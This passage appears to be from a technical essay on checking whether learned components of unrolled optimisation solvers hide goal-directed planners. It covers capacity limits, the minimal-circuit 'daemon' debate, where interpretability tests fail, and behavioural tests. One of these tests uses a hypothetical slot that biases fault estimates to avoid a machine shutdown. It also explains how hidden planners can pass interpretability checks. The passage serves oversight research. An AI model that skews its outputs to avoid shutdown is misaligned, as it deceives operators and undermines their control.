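Later constructions look more like modern slots. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) proves that an ordinary 23-layer feed-forward network, applied repeatedly to its own output, can work as a programmable computer. It can read and write memory, branch on a condition, and execute SUBLEQ, which subtracts one memory cell from another and jumps to another part of the program if the result is zero or negative. This one instruction is enough to write any program. *Looped Transformers as Programmable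 Computers* (2023) gives a similar construction for Transformers, in which the network's input contains both the instructions and the data, and the weights only interpret the instructions. Limiting what the weights can store therefore does not limit which programs the network can run.

These results refute the general claim that small networks can't plan, but they are weak evidence about any actual slot. The proofs construct suitable weights and don't show that training would find them. The slot's state would also have to contain a program, and nobody writes programs into the signals that a sparse-coding network receives. Most unrolled networks also have few iterations. If each pass executes one instruction, a slot that runs 16 times executes only 16 instructions, too few for much planning. This limit doesn't apply to a solver that keeps iterating until its state settles.

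A slot with a little carried state can use the template to test its options. Suppose a slot sets ISTA's step size, and the designer gives it the current Lasso cost as an input. With a few carried numbers, it can try a small, a medium and a large step, record how much the cost fell each time, and use the best step size from then on. It needs only a few comparisons per call, because the template computes the result of each option. The slot still represents outcomes, ranks them and selects an output accordingly, so it meets the definition of goal-directed computation. Lowering the Lasso cost is a harmless goal, but the example shows that a bound on a slot's own operations has to be combined with a limit on its memory. Without carried state or some other feedback on its earlier outputs, this slot could not compare its trials.

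### How much information messages can carry

In a message-passing network, a slot at one node gets information about distant nodes only through messages. Narrow messages limit how much of that information reaches the slot, however much it can compute.

A graph of 10,000 nodes might consist of two halves joined by only two edges, with each message limited to one 32-bit number. At most 64 bits then cross from one half to the other in each round, so 20 rounds carry at most 1,280 bits. If each of the 5,000 nodes on the left holds an independent yes-or-no value, the nodes on the right can't receive all 5,000 values. A planner on the right therefore can't reliably find the best choice if that choice depends on all of them.

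*What graph neural networks cannot learn* (Loukas, 2019) proves much more general limits. Computer scientists had already proved how many rounds a group of computers needs to solve various problems on a graph if each can send only short messages to its neighbours. Loukas shows that a message-passing neural network can't do better than such a group with a similar message size, so these limits also apply to the networks. The table lists some of the results for a graph of $n$ nodes. The depth $d$ is the number of layers, and the width $w$ is the largest number of values that a node stores. $\Omega$ means "grows at least as fast as", ignoring constant factors.

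| Problem | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Detect a cycle of a given odd length (5 or more) | $dw = \Omega(n / \log n)$ |
| Compute the longest distance between any two nodes | $dw = \Omega(n / \log n)$ |
| Find an approximately shortest path or minimum cut | $d\sqrt{w} = \Omega(\sqrt{n} / \log n)$ |
| Find the largest set of nodes with no edges between them, at constant width | $dw = \Omega(n^2 / \log^2 n)$ |

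If the graph grows from 10,000 to a million nodes, for example, the requirement for detecting odd cycles grows about 67-fold. These bounds are attractive for an argument against agency because they hold for any training method, even if every layer can compute any function. The shortest-path bound also concerns a standard planning problem, finding a route. A network that is too narrow and shallow can't find a nearly shortest route in every graph.

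Loukas also tested the theory by training 240 networks to decide whether a graph contains a four-node cycle. Even small networks did this perfectly on graphs of up to 16 nodes. On larger graphs, no network got above 95% accuracy, and on the largest, none reached 80%. Accuracy depended mainly on the product of depth and width, as the bounds suggest. The experiment can't prove that better training wouldn't help, and Loukas claims only that the results show the right trend.

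The bounds have several gaps for someone who wants to exclude planning in a particular network. They are worst-case results, so each proves that the network fails on some graph, but the designer's graphs may be easier. They leave out constants, so nobody can tell whether a given graph is too large by putting $d = 20$ and $w = 64$ into the table. They also concern problems that involve the whole graph, whereas a slot could plan locally by choosing a message for its effect on one neighbour.

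Some designs avoid the limits. Loukas notes that if a powerful final component reads the states of all the nodes, one layer of message passing is enough to compute anything. Kuck and colleagues' learned operator has a similar advantage because it receives the gaps for all factor-to-variable messages at once. In Garcia Satorras and Welling's network, the relevant width includes the vectors stored at the nodes. A tester who looked only at belief propagation's own messages, which may contain just two numbers, would badly underestimate this width.

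The bound no longer applies if width is unrestricted. Loukas proves that a message-passing network can compute whatever a computer can if its layers are powerful enough, every node has a unique label, and there are enough layers for information to cross the graph. Withholding the labels can also limit a network. In the cycle experiment, networks without them couldn't learn the task even on the training graphs. But any inputs that differ from node to node can serve as labels, and the real-valued messages in a practical inference problem will usually differ.

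### A slot that fits in a table

The capacity argument works best for a slot that receives one 8-bit number, returns one number, and keeps no state between calls. Such a slot has 256 possible inputs, so a tester can run all of them and read the whole table of results.

Suppose this slot replaces soft-thresholding with a threshold of 1, and its inputs run from −4 to almost 4 in steps of 1/32. The entry for 3 should be close to 2, and every entry between −1 and 1 should be close to 0. When plotted, the table should look like the soft-thresholding curve, perhaps with some improvements from training, so a single strange entry would stand out. The rule of three is unnecessary because every input is tested.

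The table still doesn't show how the slot computes its entries. The slot could be comparing candidates, as in the earlier example. But the designer can now replace the slot with the table, which gives the same outputs and only retrieves stored numbers. The strong claim then holds for the slot because the designer has removed whatever computation was inside it.

A small table does not by itself rule out goal-directed computation in the whole network, because the template applies the table many times and passes results from one step to the next. Simple rules can produce complicated computation when many copies interact. Rule 110, for example, is a table of eight entries that gives a cell's next value, 0 or 1, from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Matthew Cook proved that a long enough row of such cells can run any program, given the right starting pattern. For this to matter in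 a sparse-coding network, the dictionary would have to connect the copies of the table in a way that happens to form a useful computer. That seems extremely unlikely when the dictionary comes from the problem rather than from training, but this argument relies on facts about the template and can't be made from the table alone.

Wider inputs soon put an end to exhaustive checking:

| Input to the slot | Entries | Time to run them all at a billion per second |
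|---|---|---|
| One 8-bit number | 256 | under a microsecond |
| Two 8-bit numbers | 65,536 | 0.07 milliseconds |
| Four 8-bit numbers | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
| Eight 8-bit numbers | 18 billion billion | 585 years |

A slot can have too many entries for a person to read even when a computer can still run through them all. A person can take in 65,536 entries as a picture with 256 pixels on each side, but nobody can look through 4.3 billion. A computer can compare them with a formula, but designers train slots to improve on the formula, so someone would still have to decide which deviations are improvements.

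Carried state makes the table harder to interpret even when the table stays small. With one 8-bit input and 8 bits of state, a table of 65,536 entries describes the slot completely, and each entry gives an output and a new state. But the output now depends on earlier inputs, and a slot that runs 16 times can receive $2^{128}$ different input sequences. A computer can still work out exactly which of the 256 states the slot can reach and what it returns in each. This becomes infeasible when the slot carries 64 numbers of 32 bits, which have $2^{2048}$ possible states.

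### Whether the smallest circuit can contain goals

Pressure to keep a component small might remove goals even from slots that have room for them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered an idealised version of this in his 2018 post *Open question*. He asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit (an arrangement of logic gates without loops) that solves a problem can be what he called a daemon. A daemon predicts well because doing so happens to serve its own goals, and it might stop predicting well when conditions change.

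He suspected that it can't, because a daemon has to work out that it should predict well, and a circuit that skips this reasoning and just predicts would be smaller. He didn't have a proof, and he saw two obstacles to finding one. The first was that nobody had defined "daemon" precisely. The second was that the useful computation could be so entangled with the daemon, in the extreme case by cryptographic scrambling, that no efficient procedure could separate them and produce the smaller circuit. It would still be possible to prove that a smaller circuit exists without giving a practical way to find it.

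Evan Hubinger's 2019 reply, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues that the smallest circuit can be dangerous under two assumptions. The argument concerns tasks such as classifying an image using labelled examples supplied with it. The first assumption is that the smallest circuit for a family of such tasks contains a learning procedure, which finds a model that fits the examples and then runs it. The second is that this procedure finds a deceptive model on at least one task. If both hold, one can construct a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively. This is possible because the pressure to be small applies to the whole circuit, not to the models it finds while running.

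Readers disputed that the smallest circuit would learn anything. One asked why it wouldn't have a good policy built in, since that would avoid the computation needed to search for one. In the extreme, the circuit could be a lookup table. Hubinger answered that a table has to grow with the number of tasks, whereas a learning procedure does not. He gave the example of minimising an arbitrary convex function, where he thought it would be hard to do better than something like gradient descent. The critic agreed that a table would do worse in such a case but still expected good built-in heuristics to do better than learning. Another reader observed that the proof doesn't depend on the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work equally well for any other property. All the evidence that deception could occur therefore has to come from Hubinger's two suppositions.

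Those suppositions seem unlikely to hold for a slot that corrects messages on one fixed kind of graph, because it performs one narrow task and has no new examples to learn from. Christiano's intuition is more plausible there, but it fails if the task involves planning. For example, a circuit that predicts a chess player's moves may need to look ahead because the player does.

Even a proof that minimal circuits are free of daemons would be of limited use for trained slots, because training doesn't search for the smallest circuit. Christiano thought the question wasn't very important in itself, since almost all realistic learning procedures strongly favour simplicity, for instance by reusing weights. A convolutional denoiser has a short description for the amount of computation it does, but it would be an enormous circuit if written out.

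### The cost of keeping slots small

Designers who restrict slots to make this argument work may lose some of the benefit of learning. How much they lose depends on the problem. Ablin and colleagues compared networks on a random 64 × 256 dictionary and on one made from images of handwritten digits. With a strong penalty ($\lambda = 0.8$), Step-LISTA performed best on both, although it learns only one number per layer and LISTA learns more than 16,000. With a weak penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$), LISTA performed best.

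The reason is that sparse estimates allow larger steps, which is also what Oracle-ISTA exploits. For large random dictionaries, Ablin and colleagues derive how much larger the safe step becomes when only a fraction $\zeta$ of the entries are non-zero. With four times as many columns as rows, as in their experiments, it is about

$$\left(\frac{3}{1 + 2\sqrt{\zeta}}\right)^2$$

times ISTA's step. With 5 non-zero entries out of 256, that comes to about 5.5 times. With 64 it is only 2.25 times, so a network that can learn nothing but step sizes has much less to gain.

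Small slots can considerably limit performance on harder problems. Zheng and colleagues improved on converged ISTA on images by more than any choice of step sizes could have, if the algorithm still had to converge to the same Lasso solution. Narrow messages also limit useful computation. Where Loukas's bounds rule out a network planning a route, they also rule out it answering a legitimate question that depends on the same distant information.

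A designer can preserve more of the network's performance by restricting only some of the slots. In a LISTA network that converges to Lasso solutions, learned step sizes should be enough for the late layers, because those layers end up close to ISTA. The early layers can keep their full matrices.

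## What interpreting the inside of a slot can establish

When a slot is too large for a capacity argument, the designer can open it and try to learn how it computes its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability researchers do this for neural networks in general, looking for an understandable algorithm in the trained weights. They can read and overwrite every number in a network exactly, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. Finding the template's own steps inside a slot would directly support Premise 3 of the argument from fidelity, that the network arrives at its outputs by the same kind of computation as the template. But the usual tests for "the same steps" are easier to pass than they seem.

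### Swapping intermediate values

Belief propagation multiplies the messages that arrive at a variable, which amounts to adding their logarithms. Suppose a slot has to add three such logarithms, and the template does it in two steps:

$$s = a + b, \qquad y = s + c.$$

Another slot might first compute $t = b + c$ and then $y = a + t$. The two slots agree on every input, so comparing their outputs can't distinguish them.

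In an *interchange intervention*, the tester runs the algorithm on one input, called the source, and copies an intermediate value from that run into a run on a second input, called the base. If the source is (10, 20, 30) and the base is (1, 2, 3), the source run gives $s = 10 + 20 = 30$, and the base run with that value copied in returns $30 + 3 = 33$. Without the intervention, the source returns 60 and the base returns 6.

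The tester then makes the same swap in the slot, using the neurons that supposedly hold $s$. A slot that follows the template returns 33. If the other slot has two neurons, one for $a$ and one for $t$, pasting in the first neuron's value gives $10 + 5 = 15$, pasting in the second's gives $1 + 50 = 51$, and pasting in both gives 60. No choice of neurons produces 33, so the swap reveals a difference that no output test could.

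*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the general definition. The tester assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons and a rule for translating the group's activity into the variable's value. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if interventions on these groups have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm. Since real networks rarely match perfectly, testers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps where network and algorithm give the same output. If the source and the base are the same input, a swap changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy, so the swaps test everything that an output comparison tests, and more.

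Geiger and colleagues, for example, built a small network by hand that checks whether two pairs of shapes either both match or both differ. The algorithm compares the shapes in each pair, then compares the two answers. With three shapes in four positions there are 81 inputs, and $81^3 = 531{,}441$ ways to choose a base and two sources. They confirmed in code that the network and the algorithm agree in every case. A realistic slot has far too many inputs for this, so the tester has to sample swaps, and the rule of three limits what a sample with no disagreements can show, just as it does for outputs.

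Trained networks also tend to spread a variable over many neurons. Testers therefore first apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function that expresses a layer's activity in new coordinates, and make their swaps there. In distributed alignment search, the map is usually a rotation, and gradient descent adjusts it until the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. If the map is too flexible, this training can make a network appear to implement the algorithm when it doesn't.

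### Neurons that the mapping leaves out

The definition allows some neurons to correspond to no variable, and Geiger and colleagues call these neurons "forgotten". If a layer has 64 coordinates and the algorithm's variables take up two of them, the other 62 are forgotten, and the test does not constrain them.

A forgotten neuron can still matter to the output. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

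$$\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= \max(x_1 - x_2, 0), & h_2 &= \max(x_2 - x_1, 0), \\
h_3 &= x_1 + x_2, & y &= \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2 + h_3).
\end{aligned}$$

For the inputs 5 and 3, the hidden values are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. If the tester leaves $h_3$ out of the mapping, the result is a slightly simpler algorithm whose last step takes $x_1$ and $x_2$ directly from the input. This algorithm describes the network accurately because $h_3$ always equals $x_1 + x_2$. Yet setting $h_3$ to zero would change the output from 5 to 1. In the simpler algorithm, $h_3$ is part of how the network gets from the input to the output, which the mapping doesn't examine.

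A slot could also contain a planner that computes $s = a + b$ by the formula, tries many candidates for $y$, calculates $(y - s - c)^2$ for each, and returns the candidate with the smallest result. If the tester maps $s$ and $y$ but leaves out the neurons that do the search, every swap gives the right output, to within the spacing of the candidates. For example, with $s = 30$ pasted in and $c = 3$, the search returns 33. Interchange accuracy can therefore be perfect even though the strong non-agency claim is false.

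The tester could detect this planner by testing a more detailed algorithm, with a variable for each candidate. But any algorithm has a finest step, and the mapping doesn't cover what happens within that step. Geiger and colleagues treat purely behavioural tests as the extreme case, where the algorithm has an input, an output and nothing between them. Adding variables shows that the slot passes through the template's intermediate values, but not how it gets from one value to the next.

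Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, suggest a stricter standard, under which anyone who excludes a component from an explanation has to justify the exclusion causally. For example, the tester could replace the excluded component's activity with activity from unrelated inputs and see whether the output changes. Excluding the neuron $h_3$ or the search for $y$ would fail this check, but excluding a planner whose result the slot discards would pass. That is the correct result for the weak non-agency claim, but it leaves the strong one unsettled.

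### A map that can fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the alignment map, a tester can map any network perfectly to any algorithm for the same task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that leads to it.
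- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain how this is possible. If a layer still contains everything about the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input and run the algorithm itself. It can then set the layer's activity so that the rest of the network returns what the algorithm would have returned, and so the tester credits the network with a computation that the map performed.

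The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one. They used Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The algorithm determines which of two orders the names appear in, then picks a name accordingly. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange accuracy was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. These models had learned nothing, so the score can't reflect a learned algorithm. The two smallest models failed to learn the task even after full training, and the map aligned them with the algorithm too, though less accurately than it aligned their untrained versions.

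A small network trained on a version of the shape-comparison task gave similar results. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy on a random network, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Restricting the map to rotations, or to linear functions more generally, removes the problem the theorem describes. On the language task, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and during training their scores roughly followed the model's performance, which suggests they pick up something real. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so even linear maps may learn part of the task. And if a network encodes a variable non-linearly, a linear map may not find it.

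The theorem doesn't directly apply to every slot. It covers networks that choose from a list of outputs, whereas a typical slot returns real numbers. A soft-thresholding layer also breaks the second assumption, because it turns many different small values into zero. But the experiments suggest two precautions for any slot. One is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy. If the copy scores as well as the trained slot, the score isn't evidence of what the slot learned. The other is to test the map on inputs of a different kind from those used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with new names, its accuracy was low.

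### Several algorithms in one network

Even a rotation can support incompatible accounts of what a slot computes. Take a slot whose hidden layer copies $a$, $b$ and $c$, and whose next layer adds all three in one step. A tester who believes that the slot computes $s = a + b$ first can choose a coordinate that measures $a + b$. In the earlier example, a swap that changes this coordinate from 3 to 30 raises the copies of $a$ and $b$ by 13.5 each. The slot then returns $14.5 + 15.5 + 3 = 33$, as it would if it computed $s$ first. A second tester, who believes that the slot computes $b + c$ first, changes that sum from 5 to 50 and gets 51, again as expected. Both testers would find perfect accuracy on every swap, although the slot never computes either partial sum.

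Méloux and colleagues measured how often multiple interpretations fit the same network, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, and they tried to identify which one the network used. They tested two candidate algorithms and found that both mapped perfectly onto the network, in 159 ways in total. Starting instead from parts of the network, they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest. Each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates.

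When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

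These networks are tiny, and none of the competing explanations involves planning. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful without being unique, as long as it lets people predict and control the network. That standard is reasonable for an engineer who wants to repair a slot, but it is not enough for the strong non-agency claim, because finding one explanation without a planner doesn't show that other explanations that fit equally well also lack one.

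One response is to ask whether two networks compute in the same way, without first describing how. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two networks, they create variants of each by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether each variant's internal activity is closer to its own original's or to the other network's. The score is 0 if the variants are always closer to their own originals, and 1 if they are closer only half the time, in which case the test does not distinguish the two networks.

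To check the test, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms, four that sort and two that count, to decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They turned each algorithm into 100 different Transformers, all at least 96% accurate. Networks built from the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between a sorting and a counting algorithm.

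A designer could apply this to a slot by hand-coding two reference networks, one that computes the template's step by formula and one that finds it by search, and checking which of them the trained slot resembles. This seems promising for identifying which known method a slot uses, but nobody can build a reference network for every possible planner. The test also leaves out parts of the slot that don't affect its behaviour, so it can't address the strong claim.

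### When a probe finds no goal

A designer might instead look for a goal directly, with probes like those that revealed the Sokoban networks' plans. But finding no goal is only weak evidence that the slot has none. A probe can miss a plan that the network stores in another form, as happened in the search for a list of moves in Sokoban. It can also miss a plan in another layer, or one that the slot computes only on inputs the designer never tried.

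The slot may also use a code that the probe can't decode. In the shape-comparison network of Sutter and colleagues, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, while non-linear maps found the variables there almost perfectly. A researcher with only linear tools might have concluded that the third layer no longer held them. A more powerful probe could detect such a code, but it could also compute the quantity itself, just as a flexible alignment map can. According to Sutter and colleagues, probing researchers debated this trade-off for years without settling it.

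How much a negative result should change anyone's mind depends on how often the probe finds a planner when there is one. Suppose a designer initially thinks a slot has a 10% chance of containing a planner, and the probe gives a false alarm in 5% of slots without one. If the probe detects 30% of planners, a negative result lowers the probability to 7.6%. If it detects 95% of them, the probability falls to 0.6%. For learned components of solvers, nobody knows the detection rate. A designer could estimate it by deliberately building planners into some slots and counting how many the probe finds, but training might produce planners that are harder to find than the deliberate ones.

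### Bounding what the explanation leaves out

An explanation provides much stronger evidence if it covers the slot's whole function and comes with a limit on the remainder. Suppose a designer explains a slot as half-step ISTA plus an unexplained term, and proves that this term is never larger than 0.01. In the one-dimensional example with the solution 2, each step halves the distance to the solution, so the errors from all calls add up to at most

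$$0.01 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots\right) = 0.02.$$

The network therefore ends up between 1.98 and 2.02, whatever produces the unexplained term. If a planner produces it, the planner can move the answer by at most 0.02. This establishes the weak claim up to a known tolerance, so we don't need to find a planner or rule one out. It works because half-step ISTA shrinks errors. If the template enlarged errors by 10% per step, the same 0.01 added at each step could grow to 0.57 over 20 steps.

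In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) show how to derive a guarantee from an explanation of a real trained network. They trained 151 small Transformers to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks all use the same method. Attention, which sets how much each position contributes, gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower integer. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 49, for example, 50 gets about 77% of the weight. The network then copies the number with the most weight to its output.

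The simplest proof of accuracy runs the network on all $64^4$ inputs, about 17 million, without using the explanation. A proof that uses the explanation can skip most of them. For instance, Gross and colleagues prove that if a network is correct on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on the sequences that combine them. The table shows four of their proofs, with results averaged over the 151 networks. The last column counts the free numbers needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, given the proof's assumptions about its structure.

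| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, runs every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% | about 1.1 billion |
| The network's division into three paths | about 34 million | 95.3% | about 16,000 |
| Also that small numbers get little attention | about 2 million | 70.2% | about 8,000 |
| Also that one pattern dominates the attention scores | about 4 million | 67.5% | about 4,000 |

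All four proofs concern the same networks, whose true accuracy is 99.9%. The gap in the lower rows arises because the proofs assume that any parts the explanation leaves out take the most damaging values. This is a severe assumption for ordinary noise, but a sensible one if the worry is a hidden planner, because the guarantee then covers anything those parts might be doing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for grading mechanistic explanations of any origin, since a more faithful explanation yields a tighter bound.

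Even the best of the shorter proofs, which guarantees 95.3% accuracy, allows the network to be wrong on about 790,000 of the 17 million inputs, and it doesn't identify which ones. It also covers only the network's outputs, so it doesn't settle the strong claim.

Larger networks are much harder. In the networks that Gross and colleagues studied, the attention scores come from multiplying four learned matrices, and a single pattern accounts for nearly all of the product. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound became useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why small errors fail to add up in a real network. The problem is worse in an unrolled solver, because errors can build up across iterations as well as within a slot. The networks they studied also had only one attention layer and none of the feed-forward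 layers that most slots consist of.

### Replacing the slot

A designer who has an explicit function that describes a slot well may not need to prove anything about the slot. The designer can replace the slot's contents with that function and measure how much performance drops. For example, the convolutional network in Hybrid ISTA helped raise the image score from 20.2 to 27.8 decibels. If a readable formula in the same place scored 27.0, the designer would keep about nine tenths of the improvement and could read every step of the resulting algorithm.

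The strong claim is then easy to check for the new system, because the designer can see whether the formula compares outcomes. But this doesn't verify the claim for the old slot. The missing 0.8 decibels might come from thousands of small corrections too messy to write down, or from a planner. Even if the score didn't drop, the old slot could still have found its outputs by searching. The designer gets a safe system by replacing the one in question, which is often good enough for deciding what to deploy but provides very little evidence about what training put into the old slot.

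The replacement has to be readable for this to work. A second neural network trained to imitate the first would raise the same questions, and so would a formula with 100,000 terms. Removing the planner also doesn't necessarily remove the effects of its goal. The hypothetical Hybrid ISTA slot preferred answers with a larger first entry. A formula fitted to its outputs would contain no goal-directed computation, but it would skew the solver's answers in the same way.

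It is unclear how often designers could find such formulas. Gross and colleagues mention concurrent work by Michaud and colleagues, who used ideas from interpretability to turn two-dimensional recurrent networks into programs automatically, but those networks are far smaller than a deep slot with 64 channels.

### Networks with discrete states

Another option is to design the network so that training can produce only something readable. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova do this for graph algorithms, the setting in which an ordinary network made mistakes on practically every graph of 1,600 nodes. Their network follows three rules:

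1. Every node and edge is always in one of a fixed, finite set of states. During training the network learns to choose among them, and afterwards it always takes the state with the highest score.
2. In each round, an attention head passes a node the message of only one neighbour, instead of a blend of all of them. In a blend, each neighbour's share shrinks as the graph grows.
3. Real numbers, such as the lengths of edges, stay outside the states. The network can use them to choose between equally good neighbours, and it can increase them by one, keep them, or pass them along an edge and add them up. It can't do anything else with them.

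A simplified version of breadth-first search shows why this makes proofs possible. Each node is either reached or unreached. In every round it looks at one neighbour, a reached one if it has any, and becomes reached if that neighbour is. The update depends only on the two nodes' states, so there are four cases. A tester who checks these four cases and which neighbour the node prefers has verified the network on graphs of any size.

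Rodionov and Prokhorenkova report perfect test scores on all their tasks, including breadth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths. They say the design lets them prove the learned algorithms correct for any test data. Such a proof also covers how many copies of the small table behave together, which checking the table alone does not. A state has no low-order bits in which a slot could pass hidden information from one round to the next. The component that computes each new state could still reach its answer in a roundabout way, but there are so few cases that the designer can replace it with its table.

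However, these networks are trained to copy every step of the original algorithm, so a network that passes the proof does what the algorithm does and no better, while most designers of structured networks want to improve on their template. The method also doesn't yet extend to belief propagation. The permitted operations can add the logarithms of messages at a variable, but a factor has to sum over the values of its other variables, which requires exponentials and logarithms. A designer would have to add these operations to the network and extend the proof to cover them.

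## Testing whether a slot's outputs depend on their consequences

A tester can look for the goal directly instead of comparing a slot with its template. If a slot selects outputs because of their consequences, changing those consequences should change the outputs. The tester can try this without inspecting the slot's internals or knowing how a planner inside it would work. It is hard, though, to work out which of these changes would also affect the outputs of a slot with no goal.

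### Systems that would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is very good at reducing the flow of water, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise on the opposite side. It gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$ if it heads right and 0.3 if it heads left. The experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, which swaps these two values. After enough trials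 to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese goes left.

The mouse also adapts to the ice, since it should set off away from the cheese if it slips most of the time. Two more experiments show that cheese is the goal and position only a means to it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. If its choice of direction no longer affects its position, it stops responding to where the cheese is.

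A thermostat doesn't meet this definition, because it would keep switching on the heater in a cold room even if the heater cooled the room. Kenton and colleagues conclude that most networks trained by reinforcement learning, whose weights are fixed after training, don't meet it either. They count the network and its training process together as the agent, since training in a changed world would produce a different network.

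A trained slot is frozen too, so it can adapt only to changes that show up in its inputs. Likewise, the Sokoban network can plan around a wall on the board but presumably can't adapt to a new rule that the board doesn't show. A test of a slot therefore has to change the information about consequences that the slot receives.

### Scoring behaviour against a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no definition with a score. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. For a single choice $d$ among $n$ options in situation $s$, the prediction is

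$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}},$$

where $U$ is the utility and $\beta$ sets how reliably the system picks the better options. The score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right],$$

averaged over the choices that the system actually makes.

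A mouse that can tell whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19, if the utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction uses $\beta = \log 2$, which gives the mouse an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. The logarithm of the predicted probability then averages −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, and the score is the difference. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always runs away from it also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative. The score is zero if the choices can't affect the utility.

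We can't tell from a high score how a system makes its choices. If the utility is minus the cost that soft-thresholding minimises, the slot that searches the candidates 1, 2 and 3 gets the maximum score of $\log 3 = 1.10$, and so does the slot that uses the formula. MacDermott and colleagues chose this deliberately, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system whenever doing so helps to predict it. For testing slots, the score is therefore useful only for outcomes that we have no reason to expect the template to favour.

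### A message function with one extra input

Suppose a solver estimates the probability that a machine is faulty. In the last round, a message function receives two messages about the machine as log-odds, and the template's step is to add them. Messages of 1.2 and −0.9 give log-odds of 0.3, or a fault probability of 0.57. The function also receives a number it should ignore, the estimated fault probability at which an automatic system shuts the machine down.

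The tester keeps both messages fixed and lowers the threshold for stopping the machine from 0.9 to 0.55. An estimate of 0.57 leaves the machine running at the higher threshold and stops it at the lower one. The slot passes on this input if it returns 0.57 both times. If its estimate drops to 0.54 when the threshold is 0.55, it may have changed its answer to keep the machine running.

A slot's estimate can change with the threshold even if the slot has no goal. Engineers might set lower thresholds on machines that break down often, so a low threshold would be evidence of a fault, and a slot trained on such data would learn to use that evidence. To distinguish this from a goal, the tester can cut the link between the output and its effect, as in the last experiment with the mouse. This requires a second extra input, which shows whether the shutdown system is connected. The table gives the estimates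 of three possible slots. The second slot adds 0.5 to the log-odds if the threshold is low.

| Slot | Threshold 0.9, connected | Threshold 0.55, connected | Threshold 0.55, disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the two messages | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Treats a low threshold as evidence | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Avoids shutdowns | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Only the slot that avoids shutdowns returns to the template's answer when crossing the threshold has no effect. This pattern isn't conclusive if engineers connect the shutdown system mainly on certain kinds of machine, because the connection is then also evidence about faults. The cleanest remedy is to set both inputs at random in the training data. Neither input then carries information about faults, so training a slot for accuracy doesn't favor using them.

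The goal-directedness score can summarise many such trials. The choice is whether the estimate crosses the threshold, and the utility is 1 if the machine keeps running and −1 if it stops. If the template would cross on half of the queries, it scores zero. A slot that avoids crossing on 60% of the queries where the template would cross stays below the threshold on 80% of all queries and scores 0.19, the same as the mouse.

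However, faults are usually rare. If the template would cross on only 5% of queries, a perfectly faithful slot scores 0.49 for keeping machines running, because most machines are fine. The tester should therefore compare the slot's score with the template's score on the same queries, not with zero.

### Guessing what the slot might care about

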